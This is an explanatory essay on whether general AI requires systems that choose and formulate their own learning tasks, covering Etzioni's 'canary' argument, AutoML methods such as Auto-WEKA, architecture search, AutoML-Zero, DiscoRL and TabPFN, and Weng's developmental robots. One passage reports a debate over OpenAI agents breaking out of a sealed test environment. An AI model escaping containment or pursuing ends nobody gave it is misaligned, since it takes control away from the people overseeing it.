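# Autonomous learning of arbitrary tasks as a threshold for general AI: why AutoML falls short and what would count as evidence

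## The claim and the parts of a learning problem

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by working through examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that does part of the specialist's work by searching for the model, architecture or settings that best solve a fully specified problem. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical system with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. Some of them argue that AutoML, however good it becomes, is no sign that general AI is near, because a person has already decided what the software will learn. They think a system counts as general AI only if it can learn tasks that its makers did not choose for it.

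The standard definition of machine learning comes from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* and has three parts: a class of tasks, a body of experience and a measure of performance. A program learns if its measured performance on the tasks improves with the experience. The definition covers a chess program that improves by playing and a spam filter that improves as users mark messages as spam. It doesn't specify who chooses the tasks and the measure, but in practice people choose both.

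### From a wish to a learning problem

Suppose a hospital wants fewer patients to return after discharge. Its managers can pay for a nurse to make follow-up visits to some patients but not all, so they want a program to pick out those who most need one. Getting from that goal to a trained model requires at least nine decisions.

| Decision | Some of the options | Who normally takes it |
|---|---|---|
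| Which purpose to pursue | Fewer returns, shorter waits, fewer infections | Managers, often under pressure from whoever pays the hospital |
| What to predict | The risk of a return, or the good that a visit would do | Managers and data scientists |
| Which outcome counts | Any readmission, unplanned ones only, deaths at home as well | Clinicians and managers |
| Over how many days | 7, 30 or 90 | Managers, unless a payer or regulator has fixed the period |
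| Which patients | All adults, or only those with heart failure | Clinicians |
| Which records | Laboratory results, past admissions, nurses' notes, home address | Data scientists, with clinicians and privacy officers |
| Which error is worse | A missed return or a wasted visit | Managers and clinicians, sometimes nobody explicitly |
| Which algorithm and settings | Logistic regression, decision trees, a neural network | Data scientists or AutoML software |
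| When the model is good enough | Better than the nurses' own judgement, or better than no model | Managers and clinicians |

Several of these matter more than they appear to. If only readmissions count as failures, a patient who dies at home a week after discharge counts as a success, and the model will rate similar patients as safe. A patient who goes to a different hospital also counts as a success until someone obtains that hospital's records. Billing codes may reach the database weeks after the patient has left, so a model that relies on them can do well on past cases but be useless on the day of discharge. A forecast of risk is also not quite what the managers wanted, because the patients most likely to return may be so ill that a visit makes no difference, while a visit might keep someone at moderate risk at home. Predicting the effect of a visit is a different task that requires different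 data, ideally from a trial that assigned nurse visits at random.

The decision about errors is a matter of values, and it affects the model's advice. Let *p* be the probability that a patient returns. Suppose the hospital considers a missed return five times as bad as a wasted visit, and assigns no loss to correct decisions. Leaving the patient alone then has an expected loss of 5*p*, and sending a nurse has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. A visit is worthwhile when 5*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one sixth. If the hospital considers the two errors equally bad, the threshold rises to one half. A patient with a 30 percent chance of returning would therefore get a visit under the first ratio but not under the second. The hospital cannot determine which ratio is right from data about past patients, however much it collects.

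A task, in the sense that matters here, is something to be achieved or predicted together with a standard of success. "Fewer patients should return" is too loose to hand to a learning algorithm. What the algorithm needs is a *learning problem*, a task for which people (or, conceivably, a machine) have fixed four things:

- the target *y*, for instance 1 if the patient came back within thirty days and 0 if not;
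- the data, a list of *n* past patients with the records *x* of each and the known outcome *y*;
- the measure of error *L*, which researchers call the loss function, a number for how bad a given prediction is when the truth is *y*;
- the permitted models *F*, for instance all decision trees up to a certain size.

Training is then a search through *F* for the model *f* with the smallest average error on the data:

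(1/*n*) × [*L*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *yₙ*)]

Careful practitioners also check the result on patients held back from training, since a model can fit old cases and fail on new ones. But every symbol in the expression has a meaning before the search starts. Problem formulation means turning the vague purpose into those four items. Task selection is the earlier decision to learn about returning patients rather than infections or waiting times.

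A computer cannot identify a worthwhile target by trying many and keeping the one with the lowest error, because low error shows only that a target is easy to predict. For example, almost nobody returns to hospital within one hour of discharge, so a model that always answers "no" would have an error close to zero on that target and help no one. Some further standard has to come from outside the learning problem. In the hospital, it comes from people who know why they wanted fewer returns.

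### Etzioni's warning sign

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni did much to popularize the claim, although another computer scientist, Juyang Weng, had stated a similar idea well before him. In February 2020, when he headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, Etzioni published *How to Know if Artificial Intelligence Is About to Destroy Civilization* in MIT Technology Review. The article argued against writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treat superintelligent AI as a danger to humanity's existence, and proposed looking for observable signs instead of speculating. Etzioni called these signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. One was the automatic formulation of learning problems. He also proposed human-level self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs able to hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

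Etzioni argued for the sign by contrasting machines with people. A teenager who wants to be independent of her parents decides to learn to drive. She plans lessons and weekend practice, notices that her parallel parking is poor, judges each attempt and uses what the instructor tells her about the mirrors. Etzioni held that machines could not even remotely do any of this. He said that people identified and framed the problem, and the machine then did a superhuman statistical calculation, which he described as merely the last mile of learning.

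He went into more detail that October in a conversation with John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, published as Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). Etzioni said a program would count as a canary if it could decide what it wanted to learn, label the data and formulate the loss function. In the hospital, the program would have to choose readmissions as its problem without being prompted, decide which past patients to count as returned, and decide how heavily to weigh a missed return against a wasted visit. Etchemendy thought this the best of the canaries. Etzioni added that none of these warning signs had yet appeared. By the same reasoning, he called the defeat of the Go champion Lee Se-dol by Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo a human victory, because a team of people had applied the technology to the game.

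In a conference talk reported by MIT Technology Review, Etzioni put the human share of machine learning at 99 percent. It is unclear whether this measures hours of work, decisions or something else, so the number is best read as emphasis. The talk's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is more useful. Etzioni argued that the two come together in people, but that an AI system can be very intelligent at a specific task and still have little autonomy. For example, a readmission model that outperformed every doctor at a hospital would have no means of detecting that the hospital's main problem that winter was infections.

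### Whether the sign would come early enough

Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post of 25 February on the Effective Altruism Forum, picked out Etzioni's practical conclusion that warning signs will precede AGI and leave people ample time to prepare. Critics attacked that conclusion more than the proposed sign, an AI that frames its own learning problems. One critic, who annotated the article paragraph by paragraph on an online forum, agreed that no impressive example of such an AI yet existed and that one would be a real warning, but doubted that one would appear within ten years. The critic argued that human-level AI would probably be very close by the time one did, so preparation that takes many years ought to start sooner. The critic compared Etzioni's position to cutting the budget for disease control on the grounds that a local outbreak will always come before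 a pandemic.

The objection is a good one, and it exposes a tension in Etzioni's reasoning. He refused to count the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, because a machine that passed it would show that human-level AI had already arrived. A useful warning has to come early enough to leave time for preparation. But the more closely the ability to formulate learning problems resembles general intelligence, the less time there is likely to be between the arrival of one and the other. Etzioni gave no estimate of that time beyond "ample". The sign could therefore be perfectly reliable and still come too late to be of much use, which would weaken his policy advice but not his view of what machines lack.

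The same critic objected to the picture of engineers spoon-feeding machines, pointing out that OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a large amount of text with comparatively little hand preparation. That is a fair correction about labelling, which Etzioni had listed among the human jobs, but it weakens the wider claim less. OpenAI's researchers had still chosen the target, which was the next word, and the measure of error. The text supplied the labels for that target, so their choice removed the need for human labelling without the machine selecting anything.

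A year later, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a more systematic way to identify warning signs. A varied group of experts names milestones on the way to some large change, then draws a graph with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first allows progress on the second. A canary is a milestone that has many outgoing arrows or is a bottleneck before an important milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone admitted that estimating causal links between future technologies is very difficult. Their method still helps show what Etzioni left out, because he named a milestone without saying what further progress it would allow. Readers have to work out for themselves why a machine that formulated learning problems would soon be able to do the rest.

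Etzioni's more recent remarks are consistent with the 2020 position but don't develop it. Early in 2026 he told an audience near Seattle that AI agents, systems that act in steps and observe the result of each, are "[p]ower tools, but still tools working on our behalf" (reported by GeekWire). A tool in this sense works on tasks that people give it. He also complained that an agent may save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one, and he thought reliability was still some way off. *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026), a column of 11 October, recounts his debate with the MIT professor Max Tegmark, in which they disagreed about whether that summer's breakout of OpenAI's agents from a sealed test environment was rogue AI or human error. Their disagreement is close to the question of task selection, since an agent that pursues an end nobody gave it has in some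 sense picked a task, while "human error" attributes the breakout to the people who framed the test. Both men wanted regulation, but Schlott, who moderated the debate, quotes Etzioni in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* as saying he was "terrified" of rules that politicians write out of fear.

### The argument in four premises

Etzioni did not set his reasoning out as a formal argument. A reconstruction that keeps to the spirit of it, and that also covers AutoML, has four premises:

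1. General AI must be able to learn tasks that its makers did not foresee.
2. Learning a task includes settling what the task is.
3. In AutoML, people settle what the task is.
4. A system that settled this alone, over a wide range of tasks, would be general AI or close to it.

Premises 1 and 2 entail that general AI must be able to determine for itself what a task is, at least for tasks that nobody prepared it for. Premise 3 adds that with AutoML, people do this and the software does not. Strictly, this does not prove that the software could not do it, but the gap is small because AutoML takes a finished learning problem as its input and has no part that could produce one. So AutoML is not enough for general AI, even if it becomes faster or cheaper.

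That conclusion can only rule systems out. Premises 1 and 2 imply that any general AI can settle its own tasks, so a system that can't is not general AI. They do not imply that every system with this ability is general AI, just as surgeons must be able to see but many people who can see are not surgeons. Only premise 4 makes the ability a sufficient sign of general AI. Etzioni needed both directions. He could rely on premises 1 and 2 to argue from the absence of the sign that general AI had not arrived. To treat its appearance as an alarm, he needed premise 4, or at least a weaker version on which general AI would follow soon.

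Each premise is open to challenge. A critic of premise 2 could point to schools, where pupils learn long division even though a teacher chose it, explained it and set the standard for a right answer. A defender could reply that instructions are never complete, so the pupil has to fill in the rest, but this supports the premise far better for problem formulation than for task selection. Premise 3 depends on how much of the work in the table above is now done by software. Premise 1 depends on what "foresee" means for a system whose training data includes something on nearly every subject people write about.

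Premise 4 is the boldest, and a crude program shows how much depends on the premise's wording. Suppose that someone writes a script that takes each column in the hospital's database in turn as a target, trains a model to predict it from the other columns, and prints a ranking. The script will produce thousands of learning problems without anyone telling it to predict readmissions, blood pressure or the patient's postcode. Nobody would call it general AI. It has no standard for preferring readmissions to postcodes, it makes every problem by a single recipe that its programmer fixed, and it cannot take on a task that has no column in the database.

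## What AutoML automates and what it leaves to people

Whether people define the task in AutoML depends on what they give the software and what it determines automatically. The classic systems choose a learning algorithm and set its hyperparameters, the settings that stay fixed during training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Later systems design neural networks, and a few write the learning algorithm itself.

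### Choosing an algorithm and its settings

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, wanted to help people who use machine learning without being experts in it. Such users often pick an algorithm by reputation and leave its settings at the defaults, which can go badly wrong. On one dataset in their tests, the best algorithm at default settings misclassified about 5 percent of cases and the worst misclassified 99 percent. Thornton and colleagues treated the choice of algorithm and the choice of settings as a single search, which they named combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization (CASH):

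best (*A*, *λ*) = argmin over *Aⱼ* in 𝒜 and *λ* in *Λⱼ* of (1/*k*) × [*L*(*Aⱼ*, *λ*, *T*₁, *V*₁) + … + *L*(*Aⱼ*, *λ*, *Tₖ*, *Vₖ*)]

- 𝒜 is the list of candidate algorithms, and *Aⱼ* is one of them.
- *Λⱼ* is the set of settings that algorithm *Aⱼ* allows, and *λ* is one choice from that set.
- *k* is the number of folds. The software cuts the data into *k* equal parts, and each part takes one turn as the validation set *V* while the rest serves as the training set *T*.
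- *L* is the error on *V* of a model trained on *T*. Thornton and colleagues used the share of cases that the model misclassified.
- "argmin" means the pair of algorithm and settings for which the average that follows is smallest.

Suppose the hospital tries two algorithms with two settings each and uses three folds. One algorithm is a decision tree. The other, nearest neighbours, predicts for each patient whatever happened to most of the similar patients in the records. The computer trains twelve models, and these are invented but realistic errors:

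| Algorithm and setting | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, at most 3 levels (default) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Tree, at most 10 levels | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 5 nearest neighbours (default) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 25 nearest neighbours | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The formula selects the nearest-neighbours algorithm with 25 neighbours. A user who compared the algorithms only at their default settings, or only on the first fold, would have chosen the tree.

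The winner also depends on *L*. Suppose that for every 100 patients, the model with 25 neighbours misses 18 returns and wastes 3 nurse visits, while the shallow tree misses 11 returns and wastes 12 visits. The tree makes more errors, 23 against 21. But when a missed return counts five times as much as a wasted visit, the total loss is 5 × 18 + 3 = 93 for the neighbours and 5 × 11 + 12 = 67 for the tree, so the tree wins. The software will minimise either measure equally well, and the hospital could not tell from the output that it had supplied the wrong one.

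### Bayesian optimization

With four candidates, a computer can try them all. Auto-WEKA, the tool that Thornton and colleagues built on a free package of learning algorithms, had to choose among 39 algorithms with 786 settings in total. Even with at most ten values for each setting, that makes more than 10⁴⁷ combinations. Bayesian optimization makes the search affordable by predicting which combination is worth trying next:

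1. Train models with a few combinations and record their errors.
2. Fit a statistical model to the records. For any untried combination, it gives a predicted error *μ* and an uncertainty *σ*.
3. Calculate how much improvement each candidate promises, and pick the highest.
4. Train with that combination, add its error to the records and go back to step 2. When the time runs out, keep the combination with the lowest error.

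Step 3 needs a formula that balances good predictions against unexplored territory. The usual choice is the expected improvement over *c*, the lowest error so far:

*σ* × [*u*Φ(*u*) + φ(*u*)], where *u* = (*c* − *μ*)/*σ*

Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ(*u*) is the area under it to the left of *u*. Suppose *c* is 0.21. A candidate much like those already tried has *μ* = 0.21 and *σ* = 0.01, so its expected improvement is about 0.004. A candidate unlike any of them has a worse predicted error, *μ* = 0.23, but a larger uncertainty, *σ* = 0.04. Its expected improvement is about 0.008, so the search tries it first, because its true error could easily be well below 0.21.

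Thornton and colleagues tested Auto-WEKA on 21 public datasets, with four parallel runs of 30 hours on each. They compared it with a random search that used about 400 processor hours per dataset. Auto-WEKA had the lower cross-validation error on 20 of the 21. On test data the search had not used, it beat the simpler methods on 15, tied on three and lost on three. An advantage like this normally shrinks somewhat on new data, because a search through so many combinations will find some that fit the validation data partly by luck.

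### Designing networks and writing algorithms

CASH picks algorithms from a list, whereas neural architecture search assembles a network piece by piece. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. For every layer of an image network, the controller picks the height, width and number of the filters, which are small pattern detectors that the network slides over a picture. A computer builds the network, trains it on 45,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection sorted into ten classes, and measures its accuracy on another 5,000. The controller's reward is that accuracy cubed. Training makes the controller more likely to repeat choices from networks that scored above a running average of earlier scores, and less likely to repeat choices from the rest. The inner loop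 trains one image network, and the outer loop trains the controller.

Each layer allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, so a network of fifteen layers has about 10²⁷ possible designs, not counting the controller's choices of which layers to connect. The search trained 12,800 of them. Zoph and Le then tuned the best one's learning rate and a few other training settings with a small grid search. Their best network misclassified 3.65 percent of the test images, 0.09 percentage points fewer than the previous best network of a similar design.

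The search used 800 graphics processors at once. It ran for two weeks according to one survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), and 28 days according to another, *AutoML* (2019), which would be roughly 270,000 or 540,000 processor hours. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) noted in *AutoML-Zero* that comparable searches went from hundreds of processors to one in only two years.

Real and colleagues also objected that architecture search used building blocks that experts had already refined, so the results were bound to resemble what experts would have designed, and that people had to put together each set of blocks carefully. In AutoML-Zero, they replaced those blocks with 65 mathematical operations that people typically meet by the end of high school, such as multiplication and sine. They deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning. Each learning algorithm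 is a program with three parts: Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes an answer for an example, and Learn receives the correct answer and changes the memory.

The search starts with a population of empty programs. At each step, it removes the oldest program, picks a few others at random, copies the best of these and makes a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction or rewriting one of the three parts. To score a program, the computer runs Predict and Learn in turn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on examples held back for validation.

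An early experiment by Real and colleagues shows how much depends on the tasks people supply. They generated data with small neural networks that had random weights, then used evolution to search for programs that would reproduce the output. To make the search feasible, they allowed only the operations that such a network needs. With a single task, evolution found the network's formula and wrote its weights directly into the program, so the program contained a memorized answer instead of a way to learn. When they used 100 tasks that each required different weights, no fixed set of weights would work for all of them, and evolution found backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks.

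The main experiment dropped that restriction. Each task was to tell two classes of picture apart, such as cats and trucks, and the search ran on 10,000 parallel processes. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The best one reached 84.1 percent accuracy on full-size CIFAR-10 images, against 82.2 percent for the two-layer network. The two-layer network is a modest baseline, and the search space could not express convolution (sliding filters over a picture), which Zoph and Le had built into theirs from the start. Still, evolution did adapt its algorithms to circumstances. When Real and colleagues cut the training data to 80 examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise that guards against memorization, while none of 30 runs with 800 examples did.

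| What people fixed | Auto-WEKA | Architecture search | AutoML-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 21 public datasets | CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs and handwritten digits |
| Target | The labelled class in each dataset | Which of ten classes a picture shows | Which of two classes a picture shows |
| Error measure | Share of cases misclassified | Accuracy on 5,000 validation pictures | Median accuracy over several tasks |
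| Search space | 39 algorithms and their settings | Layers of filters in listed sizes | Programs of 65 operations in three parts |
| Budget | Four runs of 30 hours per dataset | 12,800 networks, 800 processors at a time | About five days on 10,000 processes |

AutoML-Zero's search space contains far fewer human ideas about how to learn than Auto-WEKA's. But in all three systems, people still chose the data, the target and the error measure, and the search could not change those choices.

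### Learned rules and pretrained models

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour by some rule. People have mostly designed these rules by hand. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, instead used an automated search to find a rule, called DiscoRL. Agents learn in many environments under the current version of the rule, and an outer loop changes the rule so that agents trained with it collect more reward. The earlier *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) found a rule using only toy environments, and that rule also worked to some extent on Atari video games.

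The newer rule is much stronger. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a version called Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari games, measured by the interquartile mean (the average over the middle half of the results). This was above every earlier hand-designed rule. Disco57 also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which were not used to discover it. A version discovered on a more varied set of environments did better still, and in AutoML-Zero, too, more varied tasks produced a more general way of learning. People chose those tasks too, and each game came with a score that defined success. It is less clear how DiscoRL's approach compares with other ways of learning such rules, since Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complained of a "severe lack of comparison" between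 methods.

Google DeepMind has also searched for learning algorithms with AlphaEvolve, a program that uses language models to write and improve code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how AlphaEvolve found new algorithms for games with hidden information. Some of these algorithms beat the best existing ones. Agents built on language models now do much of the other work in machine learning, from preparing data to training models.

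For tables of data like the hospital's, a different approach removes the search almost entirely. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, also in Nature, presented a version of TabPFN, a neural network that its developers train once and users then apply to new tables. A user gives it the whole table of past patients with their outcomes, plus the new patients, and it returns predictions without any change to its weights. *From keypoints to classifications*, which applies TabPFN to screening for poor head posture, gives the formula that the network learns to approximate:

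*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) ∝ ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *φ*) *p*(*D* | *φ*) *p*(*φ*) d*φ*

Here *D* is the table, *x* is a new patient's record and *y* is the outcome to predict. Each *φ* is a mechanism that could have produced the table, such as one in which age and past admissions together raise the risk of readmission. The formula averages the predictions of all these mechanisms, giving more weight to those that are more plausible beforehand, *p*(*φ*), and that fit the table better, *p*(*D* | *φ*). Nobody could compute this average exactly for a realistic range of mechanisms, so the developers generated many artificial tables from a chosen range of mechanisms and trained the network to predict missing outcomes in them.

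TabPFN therefore needs no tuning for each new dataset. The work that an outer loop used to do for each user now happens once, before release, and the developers' choice of artificial tables replaces the search space. Users still make the decisions about the task. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, the researchers ran TabPFN in its default configuration, but they chose which disease to predict, added a step to correct the probabilities and classified everyone with a probability above 0.5 as ill. As with the nurse visits, that cutoff treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which doctors who screen for a treatable disease may well dispute.

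Its accuracy advantage is also open to dispute. *From keypoints to classifications* describes TabPFN as equal to the best AutoML systems and much faster, while a 2026 comparison found what its title states, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

### Unfamiliar kinds of data

A system that needed no expert help would have to handle data unlike any its designers had worked with. NAS-Bench-360, a set of ten tasks released in the early 2020s, extended architecture search beyond ordinary photographs to data such as heart recordings, protein structure and traces of cosmic rays. Several leading methods performed inconsistently across the ten tasks, and some of the results were extremely poor. The AutoML Decathlon, a 2022 competition, was a stricter test because it scored entries on ten tasks that the entrants had not seen. This is closer to what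 the first premise requires, though the organizers still provided every task as a finished learning problem.

The original work makes the reason for the poor results fairly clear. Sliding filters suit photographs because a cat looks much the same anywhere in the picture. When Zoph and Le moved from pictures to text, they wrote a new search space made of components that process a sequence one step at a time, rather than running the same search on new data. So people who knew something about language had done part of the adapting before the search began.

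More recent systems transfer better, within limits. The best algorithm from AutoML-Zero also beat the two-layer network on house numbers (88.1 percent against 85.1), on shrunken photographs from a larger collection and, very narrowly, on pictures of clothing. But these tasks all use pictures, and Real and colleagues had to retune the program's constants for images of a different size. Disco57's transfer to other games is more impressive because the rule itself stayed the same, but a game with a score is still a familiar kind of task for a reinforcement-learning rule. TabPFN covers many subjects as long as the table is fairly small. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* left it out of one comparison because the 813,878 training examples far exceeded its recommended size.

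### The regress of outer loops

Some critics hold that this automation can never be complete. Liu (2018), in *A Very Brief and Critical Discussion on AutoML*, pointed out that every outer loop is itself an algorithm with settings. Bayesian optimization, for example, needs a type of statistical model and a formula for choosing the next candidate. Researchers can add another loop to make those choices, but that loop has settings too, so Liu argued that human experts always configure the outermost one. He called all such systems narrow AutoML and reserved the name generalized AutoML for a system that needs no expert, which he thought close in spirit to general AI.

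In Auto-WEKA, for example, both optimizers had settings of their own, such as the share of past results that one of them treats as good (15 percent by default). Thornton and colleagues left these settings at the values the optimizers' inventors had chosen. They said that tuning them might bring small further gains but would need another round of training and validation data.

Kriuk (2026) extends the same argument into a way of counting human decisions. The monograph, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, contains no experiments. Kriuk holds that no decision disappears, because any decision the user does not make is left to a default that people chose or a search that people designed. A count of the human decisions in a system should therefore include those in the procedure that built it. Kriuk concedes that the count has no natural end, because somebody also designed that procedure, and proposes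 stopping at whatever the research community takes for granted.

The regress can stop at a fixed procedure that works for many tasks. Evolution shaped the way a rat learns, and nobody adjusts the rat's learning rate before it enters a new maze. Evolution had settings too, such as the mutation rate, but no expert chose them, and no one has to revise them for each maze. Kriuk comes close to this view. He observes that the human nervous system is far more complex than any AI system yet leaves much less for an outsider to configure, and his definition of adaptive intelligence allows constants as long as they are the same for every task. So although every learning system has some origin that it did not choose, it doesn't follow that a person must step in whenever the task changes.

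However, evolution needed an enormous number of lives to produce its procedure, and any fixed procedure will suit some tasks better than others, as the no-free-lunch theorem makes precise. Such a procedure can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. In AutoML-Zero, the evolutionary search sometimes produced a calculation that happened to give a good learning rate on the search tasks and a bad one elsewhere. Real and colleagues had to find such lines by hand and replace them with tunable constants. DiscoRL and TabPFN are better examples of a procedure that stays fixed while the tasks vary, and they are reason to think that Liu's regress can end in practice, at least for games and small tables.

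But even a complete answer to Liu would leave premise 3 standing. Liu's argument concerns settings, and a learning algorithm without a single setting would still need a target and a measure of error. Liu himself defined generalized AutoML as performing a machine-learning task without expert effort, which presupposes that someone has supplied the task. Kriuk's measure of progress has the same feature. He proposes an adaptivity index

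*α* = (1 − *h*/*h*ₘₐₓ) × *ρ*

in which *h* is the number of settings that people must choose for a typical task, *h*ₘₐₓ is the number for a system tuned entirely by hand, and *ρ* is performance relative to that system. If a hand-tuned system needs 50 settings and a new one needs 5 and performs 95 percent as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A system with no settings and full performance would score 1, even if people had chosen every task it ever learned. Kriuk accepts this, and says that only general systems, a stage beyond adaptive ones, form their own goals.

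### Generating the prediction problem

Some researchers have tried to automate problem formulation directly. *A Level-wise Taxonomic Perspective on Automated Machine Learning to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker Santu, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) ranks AutoML systems by how much of a data scientist's job they take over.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people program the learning algorithm | Python |
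| 1 | Runs a ready-made learning algorithm | Basic decision-tree code |
| 2 | Also helps to compare and test models, as a separate step | scikit-learn |
| 3 | Trains, compares and tests models in one search | Auto-WEKA |
| 4 | Also turns raw records into useful inputs | ML Bazaar |
| 5 | Also builds the labelled training examples | ComposeML |
| 6 | Also formulates the task and recommends results | None in 2020 |

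In the hospital, a level 5 system could go through years of admission records and mark which patients came back within thirty days, once someone had told it that this was the outcome to predict. Level 6 would include the earlier conversation in which managers and data scientists work out what to predict and whether the records can support it. Karmaker Santu and colleagues reported that people still did this by hand, often slowly and with many misunderstandings. They also cited practitioners' advice that a few hours spent choosing the right prediction goal can save weeks of work on the wrong problem. A company that wants to know whether people enjoy its app may do better to predict sessions per week, which is less relevant but much easier to define.

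Karmaker Santu and colleagues suggested that researchers had avoided task formulation because judging it is largely subjective. Their levels also stop short of full task selection. They imagined level 6 as an assistant that guides a domain expert through her data, so the expert still brings a purpose.

The best-known early attempt is Trane, a formal language for describing prediction problems over linked tables, which Benjamin Schreck and Kalyan Veeramachaneni of MIT introduced in 2016. A program can automatically enumerate the problems that part of the language describes. It picks something to make predictions about, such as a patient, then a column, a condition that selects some of the rows, and an operation such as a count, a sum or a maximum over a future period. Each combination is a prediction problem, such as "How many emergency admissions will this patient have in the next 90 days?"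 or "What will this patient's highest bill be next month?" The program can calculate the correct answers from past records.

Trane therefore improves on a script that takes each existing column as a target, because it can define outcomes that no column contains. But it produces far too many problems. With 20 columns, 5 conditions, 4 operations and 3 periods, the hospital would get 20 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,200 problems about patients alone. Schreck and Veeramachaneni applied the method to a dataset of Walmart store sales and got more than a thousand problems, only one of which had been the subject of a public data-science competition using that dataset.

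People have to pick out the useful problems. Karmaker Santu and colleagues noted that Trane and similar tools have no component that recommends problems to a particular user, and thought that one would require a good model of what users prefer. A hospital could try to build one by recording which suggestions its managers accept and training a model to rank new suggestions. Ranking would then be another learning problem, with the managers' past choices as its target.

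## What it means for a system to choose its own task

If a program ranked Trane's 1,200 problems by what the hospital's managers had liked before, it would pick a prediction problem that nobody had named, but it is unclear whether the program would have chosen its own task. Premise 2, that learning a task includes settling what the task is, is ambiguous in the same way, because "settling" could cover anything from filling in a missing detail to deciding what is worth wanting. The phrase "without human task selection" can mean at least five things.

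| Sense | What people provide | What the system works out | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the means | A stated task | How to do it | AutoML finds the model that best predicts returns within thirty days |
| Inferring the goal | A situation built around an unstated goal | What the goal is | A program sees which patients the nurses visit and works out that the visits are meant to prevent returns |
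| Formulating the problem | A vague purpose | The target, data, measure of error and permitted models | Told only that fewer patients should return, a program settles on thirty days, unplanned returns and a five-to-one ratio of errors |
| Generating practice | A fixed end | Exercises that lead towards it | A program invents patient histories on which to improve its predictions |
| Setting ends | No purpose at all | What is worth achieving | A program concludes that the hospital should care less about returns and more about loneliness |

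Choosing the means is too weak to support premise 2. A chess program finds moves that its programmers never listed, but it did not choose to play chess.

Inferring the goal is harder, and small children do it well. *Task Muddiness, Intelligence Metrics, and the Necessity of Autonomous Mental Development* (Weng, 2008) describes a test item for two-year-olds. Five stalls in a row carry black, red, yellow, blue and green cards. The examiner puts a black block in the black stall, then moves a red block from the table to the red stall and back again, nodding and pointing. The child passes by putting the other four blocks in the right stalls on any one trial, however much help came before. Nobody tells the child to match the colours. The examiner has still fixed the right answer in advance, so a child who made up a different game with the blocks would fail. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games for AI agents,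 also requires the player to infer the goal.

Formulating a problem differs from this because there may be no hidden answer to find. The hospital managers who want fewer patients to return may never have thought about whether to count returns over 30 days or 90. Someone has to decide, and a good choice depends on what the hospital can do with the forecast.

The teenager in Etzioni's example makes up her own exercises when she practices parallel parking, and some curiosity-driven AI systems do the same. In both cases, an existing end determines which exercises are useful. A system would have no purpose from outside only if it set its own ends.

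### Weng's developmental robots

Juyang Weng, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, approached the question through robotics. In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (*Science*, January 2001), he, McClelland and colleagues contrasted two ways to build an intelligent machine.

| Step | Manual development | Autonomous development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start with a task that the engineer understands and the machine does not | Design a body for the conditions in which the robot will work, such as land or water |
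| 2 | Design a representation for that task | Design a developmental program |
| 3 | Write a program for the task, using the representation | Start the program at the robot's "birth" |
| 4 | Run the program on the machine | "Raise" the robot by interacting with it in real time |

A representation is the form in which a program holds the information that matters for a task. For readmissions, it might be a list of numbers that includes the patient's age and past admissions. Weng and colleagues placed ordinary machine learning under manual development, because in their view it only adjusts the parameters of a representation that an engineer designed for one task. A developmental program has to build its own representations. They listed five properties that separate the two kinds of program:

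| Property | Traditional program | Developmental program | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not task-specific | No | Yes | The same program must serve for any job that people can teach the robot |
| Tasks are unknown | No | Yes | The programmer does not know what the robot's future owners will teach it |
| Generates a representation of an unknown task | No | Yes | The robot forms its own internal categories for new knowledge and skills |
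| Animal-like online learning | No | Yes | The robot learns in real time while it acts |
| Open-ended learning | No | Yes | Skills accumulate, so that a robot learns to hold a pen before it learns to write |

Their own prototype was SAIL, a robot with two video cameras and a hand. A person pushed it along the corridors of a large building, and afterwards it could find its way through similar surroundings. People also showed it toys and helped its hand reach them, until it could recognize the toys and reach for them unaided. Between lessons it explored, while a "robot-sitter" pressed a "good" or "bad" button to encourage or discourage what it did.

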